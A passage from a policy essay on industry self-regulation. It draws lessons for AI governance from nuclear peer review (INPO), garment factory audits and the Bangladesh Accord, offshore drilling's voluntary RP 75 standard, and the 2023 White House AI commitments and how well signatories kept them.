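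The accident and performance figures can't establish that the consortia were "key", since INPO has no comparison group and IOSA has a poorly matched one. The concern about burdens is a reason to start with a modest bar, as INPO did. But INPO could later raise it because utilities would have found it very hard to leave and the NRC could close a plant that ignored its peers. How well the model suits AI depends on whether AI companies are in a similar position.

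The 26 utility chief executives were few enough to fit in one room, and there are even fewer frontier AI developers. But American utilities in the 1980s were mostly local monopolies, so a plant manager could welcome an inspector from another utility without worrying about losing customers. An AI company has much more to lose by showing an unreleased model to a rival's engineers. Airlines also compete, and IOSA shows that an industry can use auditors instead of competitors' staff. An AI programme would probably have to do the same, but it would then lose some of the expertise and the embarrassment in front of peers that made INPO's visits effective.

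After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry hardly expanded for three decades. It is less clear that a disaster at one AI company would hurt the others this much. Its customers might move to its rivals, who would then have little reason to help prevent the next accident. Barnett and King's share-price method could provide some evidence. If an accident at one AI developer raises the share prices of others, peer pressure is likely to be weak.

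A bigger difficulty is that there is no known standard for operating very advanced AI systems safely. INPO also began without an inspection method, but utilities had been running commercial reactors for about two decades, and its inspectors could study the best plants. Nobody has comparable experience with very advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, says its three core mandates are identifying best practices, advancing research and sharing information. These are sensible steps to take before inspections begin, but none of them involves grading members or telling a chief executive in front of his competitors that his company ranks last.

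Security against theft and sabotage may be easier to inspect than the models' behaviour. For this narrower problem, RAND has looked at how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards.

American AI developers also have no equivalent of the NRC, which licenses every reactor before it runs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the academic literature, describes proposals for private auditors to check a company's governance and security under public oversight, while public bodies carry out the evaluations that matter most for safety. Other researchers have looked to nuclear liability law, which can require operators to insure themselves.

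Compulsory insurance might be the easiest of these to copy. Insurers would have a financial reason to read the audits, and a company that left the programme would have to explain why to its insurer. But insurers would still need reliable grades to set premiums. They also could not order a plant to shut down, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom more than a year after INPO first gave the plant a 5.

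## Garment factories: certificates before the disasters and a binding agreement after

Garment factories and the brands they supplied had much more control over their audits than nuclear utilities, which could not choose INPO's inspectors or tell them what to ignore. Brands began hiring auditors after child labour scandals in the 1990s, and in 2011 Walmart alone paid for more than 9,800 factory inspections, according to GBH's *Factory Audits and Safety Don't Always Go Hand in Hand* (2013). An investment analyst told GBH that companies were paying the auditing firms "to essentially protect their brand".

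The industry calls these checks social audits because they cover pay, hours, child labour and other working conditions as well as health and safety. The most prestigious certificate was SA8000, which Social Accountability International, a non-profit in New York, created in 1997. The New York Times' *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012) reported that 3,083 factories in 66 countries had the certificate by late 2012. Social Accountability International left inspections to commercial firms, which were licensed by an affiliate and competed for customers.

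*More for show than safety*, by the human rights group ECCHR, explains that either the company being inspected or one of its buyers hires the auditing firm. Even when a brand ordered the audit, the factory might pay for it. In Bangladesh, a basic social audit from the French firm Bureau Veritas cost the factory $1,200, according to *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025).

### The fire at Ali Enterprises

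On 11 September 2012 fire broke out at Ali Enterprises, a factory in Karachi that mostly made jeans for the German discount retailer KiK. More than 250 people died. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* summarises a Pakistani government report, which found that the building had no fire alarms and that both exits on the second floor were permanently locked. Grids covered the windows. The owners had illegally built a wooden mezzanine, which burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

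The factory had received its SA8000 certificate three weeks earlier. RINA, the Italian firm that issued it, had never visited the factory and had left the inspection to a Pakistani company, RI&CA. RI&CA's work led to 118 certificates between 2007 and 2012, about five times the annual rate of Bureau Veritas, which awarded 46 in Pakistan over a period twice as long.

Pakistan's commerce ministry made the incentives worse. To promote the clothing industry, it offered factories up to $4,100 towards an SA8000 inspection, but paid the full amount only if the factory passed. In 2011 Social Accountability International advised the three licensed firms to stop accepting this money unless they could show they were impartial. Two stopped, but RINA's Pakistani partner continued.

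RINA stood by the audit after the fire and later claimed photographs showed emergency exits. Workers' accounts suggest how a dangerous factory could look acceptable during an audit. One survivor told Clean Clothes Campaign that managers installed fire extinguishers only when auditors were due. Others said managers had threatened to dismiss them if they told auditors the truth.

A more independent inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, had found a locked fire exit each time he visited the factory, in 2010, 2011 and July 2012. He was inspecting it for a European clothing company that was considering it as a supplier. He told The New York Times that the owners replied they had SA8000 certification and did not care whether he passed them. The certificate dates from August, so they may have been relying on one they only expected to receive.

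The cause of the fire is also disputed. In Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012*, a former head of the local industrial association blames sabotage, while a labour campaigner says the factory had sealed its exits and windows. Both may be right, because arson would explain the fire but not why so many people were unable to get out.

### Whether buyers relied on the certificates

KiK said it had relied on outside audits. In a statement that appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, it described four audits by an independent firm, which continued "until no fire safety findings were left". The last was in December 2011. KiK also mentioned the SA8000 certificate and wrote that it had placed its orders in good faith.

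This is direct evidence of reliance, but KiK had a reason to say so, because it was defending itself against blame for the deaths. The SA8000 certificate came too late to explain why KiK chose the factory and could have reassured KiK for at most the last three weeks. The earlier audits matter more. If Shaikh's account is accurate, they gave the factory a clean result on fire safety between two visits on which he found a locked exit.

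Walsh and Greenhouse (2012), in *Factory cleared for safety before deaths*, reported that many Western garment and electronics companies relied on auditing groups to approve cheap suppliers. Pakistan's government subsidised certificates, evidently because it believed they brought in orders. Order books and inspection records would be more convincing evidence, because they could show whether factories gained customers after certification and whether those customers then checked them less often.

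When the owners faced murder charges, their lawyer cited the certificate as proof that they had run a model factory.

### What the auditors did not check at Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, near Dhaka in Bangladesh, was built as six floors of shops and offices on a former pond, without proper approval. The structure was too weak for the weight and vibration of industrial machinery, but garment factories moved in, and the owner added more floors. On 23 April 2013 officials ordered an evacuation because of visible cracks. Managers told workers to return, and the building collapsed the next morning, killing more than 1,100 people.

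Several factories in the building had been through social audits. *Oversight and accountability in the social auditing industry* identifies two that had gone through the process of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), an industry programme. One of BSCI's auditors was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. Before the collapse, TÜV Rheinland described its audit reports as "a passport for the world market", according to ECCHR. The company's *Bangladesh* (2018) says that the building's structure was outside the scope of its audit there in June 2012, and that a German government body had therefore cleared it of joint responsibility. HuffPost's *Bangladesh Collapse Shows Safety Audit Shortcomings* quotes BSCI's managing director as saying after the collapse that it was important "not to expect too much from the social audit".

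Loblaw knew the limits of the audit. The Canadian retailer's clothing orders accounted for about half the work of New Wave, a manufacturer in the building, and it had hired Bureau Veritas to check suppliers against its code of conduct. An audit that included the building's structure would have cost another $2,000, but Loblaw chose the basic audit. Loblaw imported about 13.5 million garments from 73 Bangladeshi factories between 2007 and 2013. At that price, checking the structure of every building once would have added about $146,000, or roughly one cent per garment.

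That price is too low to explain the decision by itself. Acting on a bad result would have cost more, because Loblaw would have had to find another supplier or help pay for repairs, and that expense gives a buyer in this position a reason not to ask.

The basic audits in 2011 and 2012 reported 30 violations, including a missing factory licence, and neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas followed them up. The 2011 report also noted, with photographs, that a seventh storey was under construction. After the collapse, Loblaw's chairman told shareholders that nothing in the reports had suggested a problem, but he admitted that they did not cover structural integrity. He seems to have been reassured more by having audits done than by what they reported.

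Victims and their families sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario and lost. In 2018 the province's Court of Appeal held that any duty the companies owed extended only to what they had undertaken to do, and that neither had undertaken to check the structure (Law Times, *No duty of care on service provider to third party*). The Supreme Court of Canada (2019) declined to hear an appeal. The decision may be sound law, but it gives companies a reason to keep audits narrow, because a retailer that ordered a structural audit and ignored the result might be easier to sue than one that never ordered it.

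Doorey objects that the lower court praised Loblaw for having a code of conduct, although the company had not acted on the violations. If courts reward companies for having a code whether or not they enforce it, a low bar becomes more attractive.

A better auditor could have prevented deaths in Karachi, where fire exits were within the scope of the audit. At Rana Plaza, even a conscientious auditor might have followed the instructions and not checked the building's structure. To prevent both disasters, a programme would need an inspector whom the factory could not choose, a scope that included the building's structure, and buyers who had to act on the findings.

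### The agreement that only two companies would sign

Unions and labour groups had been trying to set up such a programme for three years. Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013) traces this effort to proposals they published in April 2010, after a factory fire in Dhaka killed 21 people. Some buyers claimed they had already found the factory unsafe and stopped ordering from it, but they had not told the authorities or the other buyers. The proposals therefore called for public inspection reports.

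PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed an agreement based on these ideas in March 2012. According to WSR Network's *WSR Success Story Bangladesh Accord* (2017), it did so under public pressure, after ABC News exposed how little it knew about its suppliers. The German retailer Tchibo signed in September. The agreement needed four major buyers to take effect. Gap had helped draft the text but would not accept binding commitments, and no other company signed, even after a fire at the Tazreen factory in Dhaka killed at least 112 people in November 2012.

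Advocates of a lenient start would have predicted almost exactly what happened. The demanding programme had two members and inspected no factories, and in December 2012 Walmart, Tesco, Carrefour and others proposed a vaguer alternative without binding dispute resolution.

### The Accord and the Alliance

Eleven days after Rana Plaza collapsed, the unions issued a revised text, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, and gave companies until 15 May to endorse it. H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, announced on 13 May that it would sign, and almost 40 companies followed within days. By 4 July, 67 companies had signed. The total eventually passed 200, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *A history of negligence*.

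The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) set a high bar for safety practices, proof of compliance and consequences for failure. An independent chief inspector would examine factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards and publish a report on each within six weeks. Brands had to require their suppliers to make the repairs by a fixed date, negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable, and stop buying from suppliers that persistently refused to make them. Companies and unions had equal votes on the steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could take a dispute to binding arbitration and enforce the award in the courts of the company's home country.

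Several North American retailers, including Walmart, Gap and Target, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. NYU Stern (2017) also lists governments, campaign groups and trade unions among its founders, but the companies led it, and it bound them less tightly. Its practical requirements were nearly as demanding. According to Just Style, it also inspected structures, electrics and fire safety, gave each factory a repair plan, and offered access to cheap loans. The main differences were how much it published and what a union could do if a brand broke its promise.

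The Accord had far more brands, but its lead in the volume of clothing bought was smaller than that suggests, because Walmart and Gap buy much more than a typical European signatory.

### How much the factories repaired

The Alliance reported a higher repair rate than the Accord. Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report* gives the Alliance's figures from when it closed in December 2018. It said that factories had completed 93% of repairs, including 90% of those most critical to safety, and that 428 factories had completed all material items in their initial plans. The Accord's rate was 77% in May 2017, according to Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017), and about 80% that October. By then, only 120 of its 1,699 factories had completed every repair from their first inspection, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Accord admits major safety concerns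 remain*.

These figures do not show that the Alliance did better. It had over a year longer to complete its repairs, and it had dropped 178 factories for lack of progress, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018) reports. Suppose 80 factories have finished 95% of their repairs and 20 have finished 40%. The average is 84%. If the programme drops the 20 slow factories, the average rises to 95% without any further repairs. Dropping a factory may still be the right sanction, but its workers are no safer unless they find safer jobs or the owner makes the repairs to win customers back.

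Outsiders also had more trouble checking the Alliance. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety overstates progress* accused it of exaggerating its success, underreporting hazards and so reassuring companies, politicians and consumers without good reason. The campaign had helped to create the Accord and witnessed its signing, so it was not a neutral critic. But it asked the Alliance for detailed information on each factory's repairs, which the Accord published for its own factories. The Accord itself admitted in 2017 that life-threatening hazards remained in too many of its factories.

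A separate body, the RMG Sustainability Council, now carries out the inspections in Bangladesh under the Accord's successor agreement. The council's *RSC BSA Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories and 156,325 defects at the end of June 2026. Thirteen years after the Accord began, inspectors had verified the correction of 81% of these defects, leaving roughly 30,000 without a verified repair. The rate was 88% counting repairs that factories had reported but inspectors had not yet checked. About two-fifths of the defects were new ones that inspectors had found after the first round, which helps explain why the rate appears not to have improved since 2017.

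An overall rate can mislead much as a certificate can, because it may count a missing sign the same as a weak column. Since January 2026 the reports have given separate figures for the fire, electrical, structural and boiler repairs most likely to save lives.

Clean Clothes Campaign says that no factory covered by the Accord has had a fire or collapse with mass casualties since the agreement began. Between April 2005 and April 2013, at least six fires and collapses in Bangladesh's garment industry each killed more than 20 people. Because such disasters had been so frequent, a long period without one is better evidence about the Accord than the absence of an American meltdown was about INPO. The evidence is still imperfect, because many Bangladeshi factories were outside the Accord, and the government and the Alliance were also working on safety in the same years.

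### Why more brands chose the stricter programme

Weaker requirements alone are unlikely to explain why brands joined, taking the number of signatories from two to 67. The 2013 agreement kept most of the 2012 agreement's terms. At companies' request, the unions added other ways to pay for repairs and dropped a requirement to move orders from a failing factory to another in Bangladesh. In return, companies had to commit for five years instead of two.

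The biggest change was the public pressure on companies that stayed out. Campaigners targeted H&M first, then its competitors. Politicians, charities and unions condemned Gap's refusal to sign, according to The Independent's *Bangladesh factory collapse*. In the worked model's terms, the benefit of joining rose sharply while the bar stayed about the same. H&M's decision to sign then probably raised that benefit further, as each new member did in the model.

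Joining the Accord also cost companies less than might be expected from its strict terms. Each company's contribution to running the programme was capped at $500,000 a year. Companies had to make sure factories could afford repairs, but could do so through prices, loans or outside funding, and factory owners would often bear part of the cost. By contrast, a chemical company that joins a strict programme has to repair its own plant.

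Gap told The Daily Star (2013) that it supported the agreement morally but could not sign because European and American legal systems differed. Legal risk may well have mattered, since an American company could have faced enforcement in American courts. But PVH was also American and had signed before Rana Plaza, so the law did not make joining impossible. American retailers may also have faced weaker pressure from unions and customers. The European and American companies differed in both respects, so membership cannot show whether legal risk or outside pressure mattered more.

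The Alliance may also have made it easier for retailers to reject the Accord. A retailer that disliked binding arbitration could join the Alliance and still say it was doing something about safety. Without that option, some Alliance members might have signed the Accord, and others might have done nothing.

The tradeoff between a high bar and wide participation was severe in 2012, but the Accord shows that outside pressure can weaken it enough for a strict programme to recruit most of the firms it wants. A sponsor can have a demanding text ready even though it cannot plan on a disaster. The unions could present theirs in eleven days because they had spent three years negotiating it, mostly with companies that refused to sign.

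A disaster alone may not be enough to bring about a binding agreement. The Karachi fire killed more than twice as many people as the Tazreen fire, but Clean Clothes Campaign's *Deadly safety hazards in Pakistani factories supplying H&M, C&A, Bestseller, and Zara* (2022) noted that ten years later Pakistan still had no binding agreement between brands and unions. By September 2023 the Accord's international successor also covered factories there, according to International Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2023).

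## Offshore drilling and the survey experiments: when a weak standard takes the place of a rule

In 1991 the federal agency that regulated American offshore drilling wanted oil companies to adopt safety management systems, but it accepted a voluntary industry standard instead of making a rule. The standard became compulsory only in October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 people and caused the largest oil spill ever in American waters.

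The agency became interested in these systems after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, killed 167 people in July 1988. The night crew had tried to start a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its relief valve for testing. Arnold, who later sat on the committee that wrote the American standard, recalls in *History of Operational Safety Awareness in the US Gulf of Mexico* that the industry had not thought such an accident could kill so many.

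The regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), asked the Marine Board of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to review its inspections. The board reported in 1990 that companies had come to treat passing an inspection as proof of safety. Inspectors used a checklist of equipment, but most accidents in 1982, the year the board examined, involved human error or operating and maintenance procedures, which the checklist did not directly address.

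A safety management system deals with those causes. The company analyses its hazards, writes operating procedures, trains staff to follow them, reviews changes to equipment, investigates accidents and audits itself to check whether it is doing all this.

### A two-year trial

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) introduced its Safety and Environmental Management Program in July 1991. According to a 1996 MMS press release, operators asked for a chance to develop the program themselves and adopt it voluntarily. Accounts differ on what the agency had intended. Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023), in *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents*, write that it had begun to make a rule, and that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, asked it to wait while API wrote a standard. The agency's later history (MMS,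 2006) describes voluntary adoption as the goal from the start. Agency staff helped draft the standard, Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), which API published in May 1993.

RP 75 had 12 elements and asked for most of what a careful operator would do. But an operator did not have to prove to outsiders that it had adopted them, and faced no penalty if it had not. The title limited the practice to the Outer Continental Shelf, the federal waters off the American coast. Arnold recalls that when he proposed changing this to "offshore", the other committee members were wary of having to follow the practice in other countries and voted him down.

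The Minerals Management Service (MMS) promised not to make a rule for two years and said it would use the time to find out whether it needed one (Minerals Management Service, 1994). On paper, this was a sensible incremental start, because companies had time to learn and a regulator with the power to make rules had set a date for judging the results.

When the two years ended in 1996, the agency decided that it did not have enough information. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government New slant on safety* reported that the agency would assess progress for another 12 months. The agency's director predicted in the Minerals Management Service's *MMS Needs More Data to Assess Safety and Environmental Management Program* (1996) that at the current rate companies would fully implement their plans in the field within a year or two. In August 1997 the Minerals Management Service's *Safety and Environmental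 Management Program (SEMP) on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS)* (1997) announced that the programme would stay voluntary.

The agency had little evidence by which to judge the programme. According to a 1997 letter from the Minerals Management Service, API had sponsored the annual evaluations of uptake since 1995, and the agency was still looking for a way to measure the programme's actual effect. For a few years companies reported what percentage of RP 75 they had adopted. According to Arnold, most said they had adopted some elements, were working on others and were considering the rest. Fewer companies reported as time went on, and many forgot the programme existed or supported it in name only. Some had written procedures but did nothing to make sure anyone followed them.

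In 2006 the Minerals Management Service asked for comments on a possible rule and received eight, according to its *Safety and Environmental Management Systems for Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas*. In 2009 it proposed to require just four of the elements, including operating procedures and the upkeep of equipment. Hart Energy pointed out that these would not work without the others, since written procedures are useless if nobody trains the staff to follow them.

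API opposed even this proposal. It argued that the industry had an admirable safety record, that flexible voluntary programmes suited companies best, and that a detailed plan on paper would not ensure better performance. The last point was true, but it applied equally to a voluntary plan that nobody checked.

How safe companies looked depended on what they counted. Arnold describes companies congratulating themselves and paying bonuses as injuries that kept people off work became rarer. Such figures mostly reflect slips, falls and dropped objects, not the risk of a blowout (an uncontrolled release of oil or gas from a well). BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, although an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers during that period.

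### What the commission concluded

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential commission's 2011 report on Deepwater Horizon, accepts that API had technical expertise but concludes that API's role as the industry's main lobbyist compromised its standard-setting. The Interior Department, which oversaw the MMS, had long been turning API's standards into regulations, so API had a reason to keep them lenient.

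One industry representative said that API's proposed safety standards had increasingly failed to reflect the industry's best practices and instead expressed the "lowest common denominator", which the commission took to mean a standard that almost all operators could easily meet. The commission concluded that the weaknesses in these standards had undermined the whole federal system because the department relied on them.

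This was a criticism of API's standards in general. On safety management systems, the commission complained that API had led the effort to keep them voluntary. Many operators in the Gulf of Mexico already used such systems on their rigs in the North Sea and Canada, so they could not easily claim that a rule would be unworkable.

The commission also found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. This is good evidence that the danger was not simply inherent in the work, but it does not isolate the effect of requiring management systems, because European regulation differed in other ways too.

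### What the standard caused and what only coincided with it

RP 75 almost certainly delayed a rule at first, because the MMS promised not to make one while companies tried the standard. Its later effect is harder to judge, because other obstacles appeared during the trial. Arnold blames the 1994 congressional election, which brought in a majority hostile to regulation, and small operators that lobbied against a rule. He says the agency's regional offices also opposed a rule, because their inspectors would find a management system hard to check. According to Weaver (2014), the MMS also lost much of its budget in the 1990s. Weaver quotes the commission's finding that industry and sceptical political appointees had alternately blocked the agency's efforts.

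Arnold says that API embraced the programme, while the commission says that API steadfastly resisted a rule from the early 2000s. Both could be right about different years. In 1993 the drafters expected the MMS to regulate and hoped it would use their text instead of adapting a rule for onshore chemical plants. Ten years later that threat had receded, and API had less reason to accept a rule of any kind. But Arnold helped write the standard, so he may be inclined to see API's early role favourably.

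I think the most likely explanation is that the agency missed its best opportunity to make a rule because of RP 75, and then had a respectable reason not to try again. If the MMS had carried on with a rule in 1991, it would have had three years to finish before the election. By the time the trial ended, the politics had changed. Arnold recalls that the agency's head office then held that a rule was unnecessary because companies had shown they were willing to follow the programme.

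The MMS may not have believed this for long. Arnold writes that the agency knew companies had gone back to merely complying with the regulations but could do nothing about it. So a voluntary standard can displace a rule even when it doesn't falsely reassure the regulator, because opponents of the rule can still cite the standard.

The case that RP 75 contributed to the Deepwater Horizon disaster is much weaker. The commission found that BP and its contractors communicated poorly about risks, and that people on the rig made decisions without understanding how critical they were to the well's safety. A working management system should reduce such failures. But BP already had elaborate safety policies, and a rule that added paperwork might have changed little.

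A general rule on management systems would also not have corrected some of the failures by itself. Federal regulations had no meaningful requirements for testing the cement that sealed a well, and none at all for the pressure test that should have shown that oil and gas could get in. The National Academies also reported in 2012 that industry and government had trusted too much in the blowout preventer, the set of valves meant to close off a well in an emergency. Making RP 75 compulsory in the 1990s might have made such a disaster less likely, but nobody can say that it would have prevented this one.

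### The standard becomes compulsory

The agency that replaced the MMS made the entire 2004 edition of RP 75 mandatory (BOEMRE 2010). It could have written stricter requirements of its own, but after 17 years the industry's text was the obvious choice.

At first, operators could use either independent auditors or their own staff. The audits varied so much in method and format that the regulator could not tell whether many of the systems worked. In 2013, two decades after API published the standard, the regulator made proof of compliance much more demanding. It required independent auditors and added four elements, including workers' authority to stop unsafe work.

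The commission had also recommended an industry safety body modelled on the nuclear industry's INPO and separate from API. In March 2011 API created the Center for Offshore Safety as one of its own units. API approves the centre's charter, annual plans and board members, and reviews its public materials. The centre also accredits the firms that audit operators' management systems. Delimatsis and colleagues conclude that API came out of the crisis with more influence, because it now helped supervise compliance as well as write the rules.

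Membership is compulsory for API members that operate offshore and voluntary for everyone else. In March 2021 the centre's members included 11 of about 60 operators and three of 17 drilling contractors. By contrast, every nuclear utility belonged to INPO. Companies outside the centre still had to follow the law, but few of them were subject to whatever peer pressure it could exert.

The new rule also did not quickly change how companies behaved. ISHN's *CSB* (2016) reports a draft finding by the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance" persisted in the Gulf six years after the disaster. The Marine Board had criticised much the same attitude in 1990.

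### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

The offshore case cannot show how much a voluntary programme reduces support for a law, because so much else changed at the same time, but experiments can isolate this effect. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to firms' voluntary environmental programmes. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists.

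Relatively modest programmes made the public, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The activists' response is the most surprising, because one would expect committed environmentalists to recognise that a weak programme is inadequate, or at least to keep asking for more. The officials' response matters too, because a company that persuades them may not need to persuade the public.

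The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. This is a problem for advocates of starting with a low bar and raising it later, because a lenient programme that recruits everyone may also do the most to weaken demand for the law that could raise the bar. The case for a law is easier to see when a demanding programme attracts only a few firms.

The same fall in support can stop a law in one legislature but not in another, depending on the size of the majority. Suppose that 60 of 100 legislators favour a rule that needs 51 votes. The rule still passes if it loses five supporters because of a voluntary programme, but fails if it loses ten.

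Survey respondents also do not hear the arguments they would hear in a real political fight, where campaigners might call the programme weak and companies might spend heavily to promote it as strong. An accident could quickly reverse the effect. The experiments are good evidence that voluntary action can reduce support for regulation, but weaker evidence of how long the effect would last.

Even a temporary effect could do harm if it delays a needed rule. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017) adds boycotts to earlier models of firms that regulate themselves to forestall a rule. When a regulator is present, activists boycott the firm to make a rule more likely. The journal version concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Whether the saving is worth the delay depends on how much harm occurs in the meantime,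 which for a rare catastrophe may be nothing or enormous.

### When voluntary action leads to a law

Two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that announcing a voluntary change in corporate practice can also raise public support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political views. One possible reason is that the announcement draws attention to a problem people had not thought of as a matter for the law. The paper notes that scholars had generally ignored whether companies' own programmes change what voters want from government, with Malhotra and colleagues a notable exception.

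The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. Malhotra and colleagues asked whether a modest programme weakens demand for a stricter rule, whereas the later studies asked about laws requiring practices that companies had already adopted. A lenient programme could therefore make a lenient law more likely and a strict one less likely. The history of RP 75 fits this, since the rule that finally passed was the industry's own text.

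Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary practice is a normal stage on the way to regulation. Individual companies try out policies, groups of companies agree on common ones, and governments can then require what has worked, adding to it if necessary. He also notes that courts may treat common practice as a measure of reasonable care, so a company that ignores it could be liable for negligence even before a law exists.

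The offshore industry had followed this route in the 1970s. After a blowout off Santa Barbara in 1969 and two large platform fires the next year, the regulator announced in 1972 that it planned to require a detailed analysis of possible equipment failures on every new platform. Companies thought this would be a monumental task, and a review of trial analyses found them inconsistent. API therefore developed Recommended Practice 14C, a shorter method for analysing common components such as pumps and pressure vessels and recording the results in a standard table. The regulator adopted it.

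API wrote both standards with the regulator's technical staff, so industry authorship alone cannot explain why RP 14C became law much sooner than RP 75. In 1972 the regulator had already announced a more burdensome requirement, so companies had a strong reason to offer something it could accept. With RP 75, the regulator promised not to regulate for two years. A reviewer could also check a 14C table quickly, whereas inspectors could not easily tell whether a company used its management system in practice.

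Regulators can also find out whether a rule is workable by imposing it. In 1972 the regulator required new wells to have underground safety valves that could be controlled from the surface. Many companies objected that existing designs were unreliable, but they found ways to improve the valves once they had to use them. Arnold himself co-wrote a paper predicting that a limit on oil in discharged water would devastate production, but companies met the limit without serious disruption. Regulators should probably discount such warnings somewhat, though a rule that demands the wrong technology can still do harm.

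### What could stop a trial from becoming permanent

The MMS's two-year trial had a deadline, but nothing happened when it passed. A lack of information allowed the voluntary programme to continue, and companies lost nothing by reporting less each year. If a rule had been due to take effect automatically in 1996 unless independent evidence showed wide adoption, a lack of information would have counted against the programme, and companies would have had a reason to supply good evidence.

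Publishing each company's results would have helped too. An official who reads only that "most companies are making progress" learns very little about whether a rule is needed and can't identify companies that have done nothing. Results should also cover the hazard that prompted the programme, which for offshore drilling means near-misses and losses of well control as well as minor injuries. The commission found that API had opposed a change to accident reporting that would have helped to identify safety risks.

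These measures work only if the regulator can still act. The MMS kept its legal power to make a rule throughout, but it had less money, its regional offices disliked the idea, and Congress had become less favourable to regulation. Passing the rule before the trial, with a delayed starting date, would have been safer than relying on the agency to pass one later. Opponents would then have had to get the rule repealed, whereas in 1997 they needed only to let the trial continue.

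A trial also has to end before the technology changes much. Wildeford says that moving from voluntary standards to regulation works well when change is slow, but warns that AI may be developing too fast for it. He also doubts that governments can rely on learning from failures if a failure could be catastrophic. Offshore regulators at least had time to correct their mistake, because the wells of 2010 still needed much the same management practices that API wrote down in 1993.

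## AI pledges and company frameworks, 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration saw its first AI safety programme as a step towards regulation, but it set no date for judging the results, whereas the offshore regulator had set one for RP 75. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

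### Eight promises with few definite terms

The companies promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. They agreed to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publish each major new model's abilities and limits. Finally, they committed to studying AI's risks to society and building systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

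The 2023 White House commitments set a low first bar. Companies agreed to give "significant attention" to certain dangers and to "commit generally" to aims such as protecting children, but the text did not specify how much would be enough. Only the commitment on public reporting required proof that outsiders could read. Companies faced no penalty for breaking their promises, and none of the commitments required them to withhold a model that did badly in testing. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would do the audits.

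These easy terms attracted wide participation. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined the following July. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action", which suggests they were meant as an incremental start.

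The administration raised the bar slightly between the first two rounds. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. A company with no prospect of overtaking GPT-4 could have signed without ever building a covered model. The September text covered any new model more powerful than the company's own best one. Neither version covered models already on the market.

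### How the signatories scored

Wang and colleagues also checked how far the companies had kept their promises. Keeping to the original wording, they turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

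The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. Companies that joined earlier did better:

| Date of joining | Number of companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 | 13.3% |

The gap in scores between the first signatories and later ones seems to have more to do with the kind of company than with the date of joining. Adverse selection could produce the same gap, if companies that mostly wanted the label waited to see how little it would require of them. But six of the first seven signatories were large AI developers that also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and these six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the companies that joined in September. Several later signatories were in quite different businesses, and Wang and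 colleagues note that some commitments made little sense for companies that largely do not develop models.

The study did not score companies outside the programme or the signatories' conduct before they signed, so it can't show whether the programme attracted careless companies or whether joining changed how signatories behaved.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 23%, because Palantir has full marks in its table but zero in its text. Whichever Palantir score is right, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero does not mean a company's security was bad, since the companies had never promised to publish their security arrangements and a detailed description might help a thief. However, each of the three indicators for weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

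Half of the companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Low scores here are harder to excuse because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

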